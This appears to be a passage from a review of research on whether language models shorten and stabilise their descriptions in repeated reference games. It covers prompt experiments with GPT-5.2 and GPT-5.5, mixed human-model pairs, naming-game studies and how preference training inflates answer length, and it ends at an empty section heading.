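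In June 2026 Zeng and colleagues, now working with Jones, tested both styles of prompt in the basket game. They call the rule about conciseness an implicit prompt and the instruction adapted from the tangram study an explicit one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each played ten sessions under each prompt, 40 in total. Each session had five rounds, and the same model played both roles. Zeng and colleagues also corrected the information the models received about earlier rounds, so the models now read that the same baskets recurred and could see feedback pictures and transcripts from every previous round.

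| Model | Words per round, general-principle prompt | Words per round, explicit prompt | Reduction | Accuracy in round 5, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,250.7 | about 465 | 62.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 710.4 | about 173 | 75.6% | 97.5% |

The explicit prompt made both models much briefer. GPT-5.2 used about as many words as human pairs in the January study did in their first round (roughly 450), and GPT-5.5 used fewer than the pairs did in their fourth (roughly 225). Both human figures are estimates based on the reported ratios and trends.

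However, the reductions in the table compare the two prompts. They do not measure how much a pair shortened its descriptions during the game, which is what the repeated reference game is meant to test. Under the general principle, both models shortened their descriptions only modestly from round to round. Under the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5's descriptions of all twelve baskets fell by 44%, from a total of 58.8 words in the first round to 32.7 in the fifth, or from about five words per basket to fewer than three. But five words is already very short for a first description, so much of the difference between the prompts was probably there from the start.

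GPT-5.5 could skip the long first descriptions that people usually need. Zeng and colleagues say this may be because its listener was another copy of itself, and they warn that very short early descriptions could harm communication with a partner who sees the object differently.

GPT-5.5's wording also stabilised. It called baskets "rect picnic", "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye", and by the end its relative lexical overlap was 1.00, so it was adding no new words. Some of its final labels stayed within the prompt's limit of one or two words, while others had three. The third word was probably useful because the pool contained 18 similar baskets.

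GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 92.5% in the last round, which Zeng and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between accuracy and brevity. It misplaced nine of 120 baskets (twelve in each of ten sessions), while GPT-5.5 misplaced three. That difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, and 92.5% is close to what human pairs achieved with the same baskets. But the transcripts show that some errors came from labels such as "dark round basket", which can stay the same for several rounds and still fit more than one basket.

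With the corrected information about earlier rounds, accuracy was high in every condition, including GPT-5.2 under the general principle. The loss of accuracy in January was therefore probably due more to the missing pictures and the misleading sentence than to the principle itself. GPT-5.2 remained wordy, however. It had averaged 1,391 words per round in January, and the corrections and other changes to the task reduced this by only about 10%. Changing the model had a larger effect, with GPT-5.5 using 43% fewer words than GPT-5.2 under the same general-principle prompt.

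### What else differed between the prompts

The two prompts differ in content as well as in how firmly they demand short messages. Zeng and colleagues print both in full, so readers can compare them.

| | General-principle prompt | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length | concise but informative, with short turns preferred | as short as possible, especially in later rounds |
| Reason to be brief | none given | a partner is waiting while the message arrives at 500 milliseconds per character |
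| What to do over time | no instruction | use the history, then cut an established label down further |
| End state | none given | one or two words, unless the partner keeps getting it wrong |
| Content of a description | shape, size, material, handles, colour, texture and other distinctive details | whatever makes the target unique |
| Confirmation | encourage the listener to confirm each placement | no such rule for the speaker |
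| Style | a collaborative game partner | very casual, possibly with slang and spelling mistakes, so as to pass for human |

At 500 milliseconds per character, a 200-character description would take 100 seconds to arrive, while "rect picnic" would take five and a half. The general-principle prompt includes no comparable penalty for length. The delay gives the speaker a reason to be brief, but the prompt that describes it also contains a procedure and an end state, so the speaker does not have to work out how to respond to the delay. The procedure includes an example in which "the red one" becomes "red".

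The casual style may also shorten messages, because people who type casually leave out articles and abbreviate words. GPT-5.5's "rect picnic" looks like a message of this kind. A model told only to write like someone texting a friend, with no rule about length, might have used far fewer words.

Parts of the general-principle prompt probably made messages longer. The speaker had a list of features to consider, and before each message it had to write down the basket's shared and distinctive features, the other baskets the listener might confuse it with, and a strategy for telling them apart. The prompt also required the listener to explain which features it was using and gave it sample phrases for expressing doubt. The word counts include both players, so a listener that followed these instructions would have raised the total even if the speaker had been brief.

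Zeng and colleagues note that the prompts differ in output format, in the reasoning that the models must write down, and in how the players should interact, so the results do not isolate the effect of the instruction to shorten. They did not run a condition that changed only that instruction.

Their comparison used the same task and models under both prompts, so it is strong evidence that prompting explains why the two earlier studies disagreed. It is weaker evidence that a model cannot apply a general principle. Zeng and colleagues call the general-principle prompt close to a minimal test of this ability, but a minimal test would state the principle and little else. Their prompt combined "concise" with a long list of features and a rule about seeking confirmation, and a wordy speaker could have been following those instead.

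Under both prompts, the text next to each round's picture included an instruction to "carry forward useful names and corrections", although Zeng and colleagues describe the general-principle prompt as one that doesn't tell the model to reuse words. The speakers' reuse of words was therefore not entirely spontaneous. The instruction also makes the lack of shortening under the general principle more telling, because the speakers kept giving full descriptions despite the reminder that earlier names could be useful.

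### Similar instructions in a game without pictures

Hua and colleagues had tried a similar range of prompts in 2025 on the four models in their word-based game, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their first prompt was Gricean. It told the speaker to give enough information to identify the target, but added that every token had a cost, so the speaker should use a shorter message if that was enough. The models hardly shortened their messages. When Hua and colleagues added the hint from the photograph study that the amount of information needed might change, Gemma, Llama and Claude shortened their messages to varying degrees, but their wording was much less consistent than people's.

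When told to make descriptions shorter every round, the models shortened them substantially, but Gemma, Claude and GPT-4o, unlike Llama, still changed their words too often. As with the photographs, the prompt that produced both short messages and stable wording also told the speaker to reuse words from earlier messages and to stop changing a message once it could not get any shorter.

Hua and colleagues also wanted a prompt less tied to the game, so they wrote one that explained the general idea of convention formation and gave examples. In one example, "the ceramic vase with floral patterns" became "the floral ceramic vase", then "the ceramic one", and finally "the ceramic". In another, the speaker reached "the fire hydrant" and used it again, so the examples showed words being kept as well as dropped. The models still picked up the shortening better than the consistency, and only Claude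 came close to human consistency in the game.

Because this prompt did not depend on the rules of the game, Hua and colleagues could also use it in their document test. The table shows the resulting competence rates, which count ties with the human agent in the model's favour.

| Model | Standard prompt | With explanation and examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 68.2% |
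| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9% | 73.9% |

All four models improved, but only by 1 to 4.5 percentage points. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompting is not a shortcut to convention formation, even with examples. The result supports this for the prompt they used, but it is weaker evidence about direct instructions, because they did not test a version suited to the document task. A rule such as "when you mention something again, use the shortest phrase that is still clear" is not specific to reference games, and it might have worked better than an explanation of how people behave.

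### Why the prompts succeeded in one study and mostly failed in another

The studies disagree mainly about what counts as success. In all of them, most models shortened their messages when the prompt told them to. Hua and colleagues also wanted the models' wording to be as stable as people's, and they compared the models with human speakers selected for consistency. Their most explicit prompt achieved that stability, but they rejected it because they also wanted a prompt that would be useful outside the game and expected this one not to be.

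Zeng and colleagues tested whether an explicit prompt could produce the behaviour at all, so a prompt written for one game was enough. There is some evidence, however, that the prompt can be adapted to other games. Jones and colleagues had adjusted the original over repeated simulations with GPT-5 until message lengths in the tangram game followed the human curve, and an adapted version then worked on baskets with two other models. Both tasks are reference games, so this does not settle whether such a prompt would help in ordinary conversation.

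One likely reason for the difference in consistency is that the June prompt tells the speaker when to stop shortening its message. A speaker that has to make its message shorter every round eventually runs out of words to remove. After GPT-4 reached this point with "bridge construction", it changed the words without changing the length. The June prompt told the speaker to shorten its message to one or two words and use the label it had established. The most explicit prompts in the 2024 and 2025 studies solved the problem similarly, by telling the speaker when to stop.

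In several of the earlier studies, the researchers added an instruction to an existing prompt and kept the rest, so the results can also show which additions mattered. With the Gricean principle, including the hint about changing information needs was enough to start some shortening, for both photographs and words. The models apparently had trouble interpreting "no more information than necessary" differently in round five than in round one. Zeng and colleagues' general principle lacked that hint, which may be one reason it had so little effect. When the instruction to shorten also included the rules about reuse and stopping, the wording became stable.

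There is less evidence that mentioning a cost helps. Wang and colleagues deliberately left any cost out of their tangram game, and they think this plausibly explains why GPT-5's descriptions stayed long. Vaduguru and colleagues found that a model became more efficient only when training took both success and message length into account. However, the models in the word-based game barely reacted when the Gricean prompt stated a cost per token. This may be because training changes the model itself by favouring shorter messages over longer ones that also succeed, whereas a model given a cost in its prompt still has to decide what follows from it. Mentioning a waiting partner may work better than stating an abstract cost per token, but nobody has tested this without also ordering the model to use one or two words.

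The models differ too. GPT-5.5 came more than a year after the models in the word-based game, and it was briefer and more accurate than GPT-5.2 under the same explicit prompt. The 15-word limit in the word-based game also left less to cut than in the basket game. Running the 2025 prompts on a current model would show how much of the earlier failure came from the instructions and how much from the models.

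## Short messages and shared conventions are different things

Under the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 called one basket "rect picnic", and another copy of GPT-5.5 picked the right basket. Two people could easily have settled on the same label, but Zeng and colleagues think the models' exchange has only the "guise" of a conceptual pact. When two people reuse a short label, each has evidence that the other has come to see the object in the same way. A model that shortens its messages because it was instructed to might produce the label without any such agreement.

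### Four results that are easy to confuse

An instruction to be brief could have any of four effects, and each needs its own test.

| Possible effect | Test | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Descriptions of the same target get shorter over the rounds, and the listener still finds it | A speaker who uses two words from the first round has nothing left to compress |
| Word consistency | Each description reuses words from the last one for that target | A speaker always says "dark round basket" in a set with several dark round baskets |
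| Sensitivity to understanding | The speaker keeps wording that worked and changes wording that failed | An easy target gets the same description and a correct pick every time |
| Partner-specific convention | The wording depends on what these two partners have said to each other before | Two strangers both call a figure "the dancer" because it looks like one |

"Dark round basket" came up in some of the less accurate basket sessions. A speaker who repeats this label every round is brief and consistent, but if the listener keeps picking the wrong basket, the speaker is not responding to the listener's understanding. Now suppose the listener is a copy of the speaker and both take the label to mean the same basket. The listener picks correctly every time, so the speaker has no failures to respond to. Length, consistency and accuracy all look ideal, and the label's ambiguity would show up only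 with a different listener.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure because some figures are easier to describe than others. Jones and colleagues compared how much wording a pair reused for a figure after a correct pick and after a mistake. In their first experiment, pairs reused more after a success, except when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person. But pairs will tend both to pick an easy figure correctly and to repeat its description. Giving speakers false feedback at random would be a stronger test, because reported success would no longer depend on the figure.

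Adjusting to a partner does not always involve a convention either. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes research in which speakers preferred "apartment" to "flat" for a partner who sounded American. When two partners with different dialects took turns, speakers switched to suit whichever one was listening. They could do this without any shared history with either partner.

### A humanlike prompt with human partners

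The phrase "rect picnic" came from a game with models on both sides. Jones and colleagues had tested the tangram version of that game's prompt with people in their second experiment. In their first experiment, people and GPT-5 had played badly together, and GPT-5's long, geometric descriptions were an obvious possible cause. The new prompt therefore instructed GPT-5 to use analogies as well as to be brief. In their example, a description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of the figure's triangles, and shrink to "leaping dancer" by the fifth round.

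The game was otherwise the same as before, and again nobody told the participants what kind of partner they had. Of the 142 people who finished, 64 played in 32 human pairs, 39 played with GPT-5 under this "humanlike" prompt, and 39 played with GPT-5 under the default prompt. The table compares the humanlike mixed pairs with the other two groups.

| Measure | Compared with default mixed pairs | Compared with human pairs |
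|---|---|---|
| Description length | shorter (p < 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.118) |
| Listener accuracy | higher (p = 0.04) | lower (p < 0.001) |
| Word overlap between rounds | no significant difference (p = 0.126) | lower (p = 0.004) |
| Participants' ratings of their partner | higher | lower |
| Participants who thought their partner was human | 59%, against 12% | 59%, against 84% |

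The prompt brought message length to the human level but improved accuracy much less. The humanlike pairs' accuracy was 1.99 standard errors above the default pairs' and 9.34 below the human pairs'. The groups were of similar size, so the prompt probably closed only a small part of the accuracy gap.

The humanlike prompt also changed the style of the descriptions. GPT-5-mini classed 53% of those in the humanlike mixed pairs as analogies, compared with 24% in the mixed pairs of the first experiment and 68% in the human pairs. The small gain in accuracy could therefore have come from the analogies, the brevity or both. Under this prompt, wording also became more consistent after a success, though the same caveat about easy figures applies.

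Jones and colleagues conclude that insensitivity to length does not explain why mixed pairs fail to form conventions, but the experiment shows more narrowly that fixing length is not enough. People found the humanlike GPT-5 a better partner and often took it for a person, but misunderstandings were still far more common than between two people.

Pairs of GPT-5 copies under the same prompt produced short, accurate descriptions with very high word overlap. However, Jones and colleagues had not preregistered this test or its analysis. They had also tuned the prompt on such pairs, so the tuning partly explains the brevity. The accuracy is more informative because it was not a stated aim of the tuning.

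### Why the mixed pairs fell short

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need shared interpretive biases to form conventions, meaning compatible habits of seeing and describing things. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same architecture, training data and prompt, so they may read "leaping dancer" the same way, while a person may not see a dancer. On this view, the ability to form conventions belongs to the pair rather than to either partner alone.

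Shared biases could explain the main result, but GPT-5 pairs made many mistakes in the first round under the default prompt, so the biases don't let the copies understand each other immediately. If the explanation is right, the biases help mainly in later rounds, by making it easier for both copies to draw the same lesson from feedback.

If shared biases matter, pairs of different models should also struggle, and Zeng and colleagues found that they did in the January basket study. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro placed only 50% of baskets correctly in the last round, whichever model was the speaker, compared with 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 25% or 33% correctly in the first round, depending on their roles. But these tests were very small, and placing only three of twelve baskets correctly in the first round suggests a more basic problem than differences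 in how the models describe things.

There are at least three other explanations for the mixed pairs' results. One is that Jones and colleagues tuned the prompt with GPT-5 as the listener, so it may suit GPT-5 better than people. Something similar can happen in training. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) includes a speaker model that did about as well as competing models with a machine listener but worse with human listeners. Tuning the prompt in games with people would test this explanation directly.

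GPT-5 may also be bad at understanding people's descriptions of tangrams. Two copies with the same weaknesses could still find labels that work for both. In Wang and Rambow's listener test, Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well as people, although its architecture and training are very different from a person's. The gap between mixed and human pairs should shrink with better models if weak comprehension is the cause, but it might persist if the cause is a deeper difference in interpretation. Repeating the second experiment with a model that understands human descriptions well would help show which explanation is right.

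The people in the mixed pairs may also have contributed to the low overlap, since players swapped roles every turn and either could lower it by ignoring the other's labels. But some evidence points to the models. In one basket dialogue, a human speaker picked up the detail of the feet from GPT-5.2's earlier messages and called a basket the "front facing rabbit with feet", and GPT-5.2 replied with the "red eyes" from previous rounds. Zeng and colleagues also cite a puzzle study in which people adopted GPT-4.1's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

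But people may also speak differently to a partner they suspect is a machine. *A model of rational interlocutors* reports on three experiments by Dunn and Cai (2025). In one of them, people gave different amounts of detail depending on whether the researchers had presented the partner as a computer or a human. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 41% of the people paired with the humanlike GPT-5 thought it was an AI. Jones and colleagues do not report whether these people did worse than the 59% who thought it was human.

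People and models also developed a shared vocabulary in *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), where they played a referential game with artificial languages. Human pairs, model pairs and mixed pairs all came to communicate reliably, and the mixed pairs' vocabularies were more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs. Artificial words may make a shared vocabulary easier to develop, because the partners do not have to agree on whether a shape looks like a dancer.

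### Do the shared words depend on the partner?

Two GPT-5 copies may use the same words because of their shared history, or because any copy of GPT-5 would describe the figure that way. Wang and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these explanations. They compared 45 GPT-5 pairs with 42 human pairs from the KTH Tangrams corpus, the source of their coloured-tangram game, and then created artificial pairs by recombining the real ones.

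Each artificial pair combined a round from one real pair with a round from another in which the players described the same target at about the same point in the game. Where possible, the two rounds also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Both sides had experience with the target, but they had never talked to each other. If shared wording depends on shared history, it should largely disappear in the artificial pairs.

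Wang and colleagues grouped near-identical expressions that both partners used, such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", and measured how many turns contained at least one of them. About one turn in five did in real human pairs. The 21 recombined human pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total. The odds that a turn contained a shared expression were 6.85 times as high in the real pairs.

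For GPT-5, the average was 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in recombined ones. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.26, 95% interval 0.99 to 1.61). Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 pairs coordinate without forming conceptual pacts. The partners' wording matches because they share a vocabulary from training and use a lot of it.

The human result is convincing, but the GPT-5 result is weaker evidence than it appears from the near-identical percentages. GPT-5's turns were so long that almost any of them would share at least one expression with another description of the same piece. With both scores near 100%, the measure could hardly show an effect of the partner. Counting different shared expressions partly avoids this problem. By Wang and colleagues' totals, real GPT-5 pairs had about 3.4 per round and recombined pairs about 2.2. This difference doesn't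 prove that history mattered, because real pairs also played for longer, which gave expressions more chances to recur. But history may have had a modest effect, and Wang and colleagues describe its contribution as marginal rather than absent.

The recombined GPT-5 pairs also had more in common than the recombined human pairs. All 45 GPT-5 pairs saw boards from a single human session, and Wang and colleagues matched their rounds by the exact piece. They matched the human rounds only by the shape's outline, so two people in a recombined pair could have been describing pieces of different colours or sizes. This may explain some of the drop in human overlap, but probably not all of it, because overlap in real human pairs also grew during the game, from about 10% of turns in the first few rounds to over 30% by round 30.

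The GPT-5 players were also copies of one model, so they had little to negotiate. If two partners already describe a piece the same way, a shared history can hardly make their descriptions more alike. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave models more room to adapt. They created 17 versions of GPT-4o and 17 of Llama 3 8B, each prompted to use a different style of language, and had each version discuss what makes a good day with every other version of the same model.

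Kandra and colleagues then tested whether the sentence structures in the second half of a conversation had appeared more often in the partner's first half than in the first half of a different conversation. This was true for both models, and the effect for GPT-4o was about as large as in a corpus of human telephone calls. Models can therefore adapt their sentence structure to a particular partner without being told to. However, this is different from adopting a partner's label for an object, and it doesn't make the conversation shorter. Kandra and colleagues suggest that the models simply condition on a long, exact record of the conversation, and the researchers avoid calling the process alignment in the human sense.

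Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-5's wordy default behaviour. Applying their method to the short labels from the explicit prompts would be more informative, because length alone can't make two-word descriptions overlap. If every pair of GPT-5 copies called the same figure "leaping dancer", recombined pairs would match as well as real ones. If some pairs said "leaping dancer" and others "kicking man", the agreement between partners would have to come from their shared history.

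### Conventions with nothing to shorten

Research on naming games shows that models can settle on a shared choice without any compression. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) set up groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if they picked the same letter and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see its last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention a wider group.

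All four models tested reached a consensus, three of them within roughly 15 rounds per agent. Different runs ended with different letters. In a version with two names, an agent that matched its partner in the first interaction kept the same name 99.4% of the time, and one that didn't match switched 97.3% of the time.

These agents pass tests of consistency and sensitivity that wordy speakers in reference games may fail, but their task is much easier. They choose a name from a list instead of describing anything, so their messages cannot be too long or too vague, and they do not have to agree on how to interpret a picture. They also change partners constantly, so they form a convention for the whole group rather than for one pair.

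*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games and found that the stronger model's choice prevailed. Different models can therefore coordinate when there is nothing to perceive. This fits the idea that interpretation causes the trouble mixed pairs have with baskets and tangrams.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They described the game to 14 models, and most of them identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery and colleagues, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), point out that the models' answers assumed a single opponent. If every agent always kept its first successful name, different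 pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree.

The reply is persuasive about the group's consensus, since an agent can know the rules without knowing which letter will win. The criticism is stronger for each agent's habit of repeating what worked, which a model could easily have learned from descriptions of similar games. Explicit payoffs are not essential, since *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that 24 copies of GPT-4o also reached a consensus without them. Training data is a concern in reference games too. Zeng and colleagues chose baskets partly because models have probably seen many descriptions of tangrams.

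### Does it matter how the partners got there?

If two partners find the right object with fewer words, one could reasonably say they have a convention, whatever produced it. Someone sorting baskets with a model benefits from "rect picnic" whether the model reasoned about its partner or followed an instruction. A definition that requires a particular mental process could also rule out conventions between people. Jones and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether people form conventions by tracking what their partner believes or through simpler mechanisms, such as repeating words they have heard recently.

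Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, define social norms by behaviour alone, arguing that a definition based on human psychology would miss norms that machines reach by other means. For a regularity in a group's behaviour to count as a norm, members must maintain it by affecting something the others act as if they care about, and similar groups must be able to settle on different regularities. By this definition, the letters in the original naming game count as norms, although the researchers gave the players a reason to care by awarding points.

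Some apparent conventions fail the requirement that similar groups could have settled differently. Anagnou and Salge discuss a follow-up study in which groups of models chose between two words. Above a certain group size, every group that reached a consensus chose the same word, because interaction amplified preferences from training. This threshold ranged from two simulated agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. For some choices, then, even two copies of a model will always settle on the same word, whatever their history.

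A purely functional account still needs the tests of sensitivity and partner-specificity, because both concern behaviour and can be run without access to a model's thoughts. On this account, the GPT-5 copies in the tangram game had a convention in the sense that matters for completing the task. The mixed pairs did not have one as good, because they used as few words as human pairs but misunderstood each other more often. Whether "rect picnic" is specific to one pair depends on what other GPT-5.5 pairs called the same basket. This should be possible to check, because Zeng and colleagues have released the data from their ten sessions with that model and prompt.

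## What ordinary training leaves out and what targeted training adds

GPT-5.5 settled on labels such as "rect picnic" only when a prompt asked for very short ones. In 2024, Hua and Artzi found that GPT-4 and other models also needed detailed instructions, and concluded that this kind of efficiency "does not arise from current training regimes". This could be because models see too few examples of it in the text they learn from, because training does not reward it, or because models learn it from human text and then lose it in later training.

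Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of good replies. Preference training makes it more likely to produce the kind of reply that people, or models used in their place, chose over another.

### Human text has plenty of examples

A shortage of examples is the least likely explanation. Hua and Artzi note that the behaviour is common in the human language that models learn from. Hua and colleagues later searched 2,000 television scripts automatically and collected 11,106 cases of a shorter phrase referring back to something. That is more than five per script, even though the search covered only things mentioned at least three times. But a character in a script probably never describes the same object six times to a listener choosing between four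 similar ones, so models may have seen few examples of the full pattern.

Seeing examples does not guarantee that a model will reproduce them, either. IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5, for example, always gave verbatim repetition a higher probability than the real human transcripts. Hua and Artzi compared the transcripts by perplexity, which averages over tokens, and by total probability, which normally favours shorter texts because every extra token lowers it. The repetitive transcripts still had a higher total probability, although they were generally longer because people's first messages tend to be their longest.

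One likely reason is that a message can be shortened in many ways. After "dirty truck going towards the bridge", a speaker might say "dirty truck", "truck by bridge" or just "the truck". Even if a model assigns a high probability to shortening, that probability is split among these versions, so a verbatim repeat may still be the single most likely message. A model that always picks the most likely next token would then repeat itself. When Vaduguru and colleagues had models choose tokens this way in a tangram task, every model repeated its description of a figure each time the figure came up, so the researchers switched to random sampling.

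The probability test does not show which stage of training produced the preference for repetition, because both models had already gone through instruction tuning.

### Words cost a model nothing

Unlike people, models do not spend time and effort on every word. Hua and Artzi give this as the basic reason for their results. Jones and colleagues make the same argument about GPT-5 and add that a model can look back at any earlier part of the conversation, potentially with perfect recall, so repeating a long description is no harder for it than writing it the first time.

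This argument is stronger for training that rewards results than for pretraining. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and people shortened their descriptions partly to save effort. A model that imitated them perfectly would shorten its descriptions too, even with no effort of its own to save. When training rewards results, a long message that works gets the same reward as a short one, so the model's lack of a reason to save effort matters more.

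Experiments with much simpler systems show what can happen when training rewards only success. Before large language models, researchers trained pairs of small neural networks to invent their own codes. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), the networks came to prefer long messages and used the longest ones for the most frequent inputs, whereas human languages tend to have short words for common things. *LazImpa* (2020) describes standard agents that communicated successfully only once their messages were longer than 25 symbols, out of a maximum of 30. Agents designed to be "lazy" and "impatient" learned to communicate efficiently. These networks had no human language to imitate, so the experiments show the effect of the reward but not what a language model would do under it.

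### Preference training makes answers longer

Preference training often uses a separate reward model, which learns from people's choices to score answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how RLHF affected answer length by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of preferences.

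| Preference data | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human ratings | 55.7% | 100 to 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions, user votes | 59.6% | 203 to 257 | 53% |
| Conversations, generated preferences | 63.1% | 59 to 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after training. For general questions, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. A simulated judge preferred the resulting answers to those from before training about as often as it preferred answers from ordinary RLHF (56% against 58% for general questions). The judge may have favoured longer answers, but the longest of eight ordinary answers did worse than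 the length-trained ones on the general questions, despite being longer on average.

The preference data had only a slight bias towards long answers, but the reward models had a much stronger one. For general questions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models learn mostly from a small set of easy examples in which the longer answer is better.

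Later work confirms that the problem persists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models often favour longer responses even when the added length contributes nothing of substance. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, applied RLHF to Qwen3-8B with a recent reward model, and its average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. They prevented this by multiplying the reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks with length:

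$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of several answers to the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this reward, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher than under ordinary RLHF. A model can exploit a penalty that is simply subtracted from the reward, because shortening a bad answer still raises its score. Multiplication largely removes this shortcut, since an answer that earns almost no reward gains almost nothing by being short.

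Some newer reward models are biased against wordy answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems, using a concise and a wordy version of each correct answer. An older model gave the wordy versions higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes low enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. However, Li and colleagues used one of the same five models, and chat answers still doubled in length, so a reward model's bias on maths problems may not predict its effect on open-ended conversation. Fixes for length bias can also have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which balancing the data by length made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted a long answer.

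### Whether later training suppresses the behaviour

These studies explain why models write long answers. They don't show that later training suppresses shortening, because a speaker can start with a long description and still shorten it afterwards. To show that, researchers would need to compare models before and after that training. The available comparisons measure related behaviour, and their results conflict.

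In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had eight Gemma and Llama models, each with and without instruction tuning, continue human dialogues. The pretrained versions generally matched the previous speaker's message length and vocabulary more closely than the tuned versions did, and often more closely than people did. By reducing this matching, tuning frequently moved models closer to human behaviour. However, the tuned versions repeated proper nouns more than the pretrained versions did.

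*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that in all eight pairs of models, the tuned version shared more sentence structure with the text it was responding to than the pretrained version did. It also shared more with unrelated text, because its replies contained more structure that could match. After adjusting for this, however, the pretrained versions were more likely to reuse a structure. Both studies measure how much a model reuses someone else's language, not whether it shortens its own earlier description.

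Preference training may also weaken other habits that help people understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and concluded that instruction tuning does not improve this behaviour and preference training erodes it. Their figures for a Mistral model in emotional-support conversations are more mixed: after preference training, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The model's agreement with people about when to use each of the three also fell, although the margins of error overlap.

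The best evidence against suppression as the whole explanation comes from a model without instruction or preference training. For their tangram games, Vaduguru and colleagues used the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B and adapted only the part that processes images. This model did not form conventions when it described figures to people. If pretrained models already had the habit and later training removed it, this model should have shown it.

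Two features of the test could have discouraged shortening. The prompt included a sample game with no repeated references, and the games used to adapt the image processor deliberately contained no conventions. A better experiment would save one model after each stage of training and have every version play the same game. Until someone does this, the most reasonable view is that preference training makes descriptions longer but is not the main reason they fail to shrink.

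### Training on television scripts

Hua and colleagues used the shortened references in television scripts to further train two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. First, a program found chains of phrases that referred to the same thing. In an episode of *Frasier*, for example, a character mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later calls it "the parade".

They turned these chains into preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected version of the same line. In 11,106 pairs, which covered later mentions, the preferred version was the original line with "the parade", and the rejected version repeated the full name. Another 10,135 pairs covered first mentions and preferred the full name. Without these, a model could have learned to use the short form before the listener knew what it meant.

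Hua and colleagues then added a new token, which the model writes before any phrase that refers back to something already mentioned. They expected the token to help the model treat first and later mentions differently, and they made further preference pairs to teach the model where to place it.

Training then had two stages. The first taught the model to use the marker while changing little else. Let $N$ be the set of all tokens in a line and $M$ the markers among them. The loss, which training tries to reduce, was

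$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\log \pi_\theta(y_t) + \frac{\omega}{|N|-|M|}\sum_{t\notin M}\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, each predicting a token from the text before it. The first term rewards the model for putting markers in the right places. The second term applies to all other tokens and keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The weight $\omega$ was 20, and this stage lasted at most 300 updates.

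The second stage used the preference pairs. For each version $y$ of a line in context $x$, let $r$ measure how much more likely the line has become than it was under the original model. With $w$ for the preferred version and $l$ for the rejected one,

$$r = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. This loss, called APO-zero, has separate terms for raising the probability of the preferred line and lowering that of the rejected one. The more common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), looks only at the difference between $r_w$ and $r_l$. If both lines became less likely but the rejected one fell further, DPO would count that as progress. This is a known risk when the two lines are nearly identical, as they are here.

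### What the scripts taught

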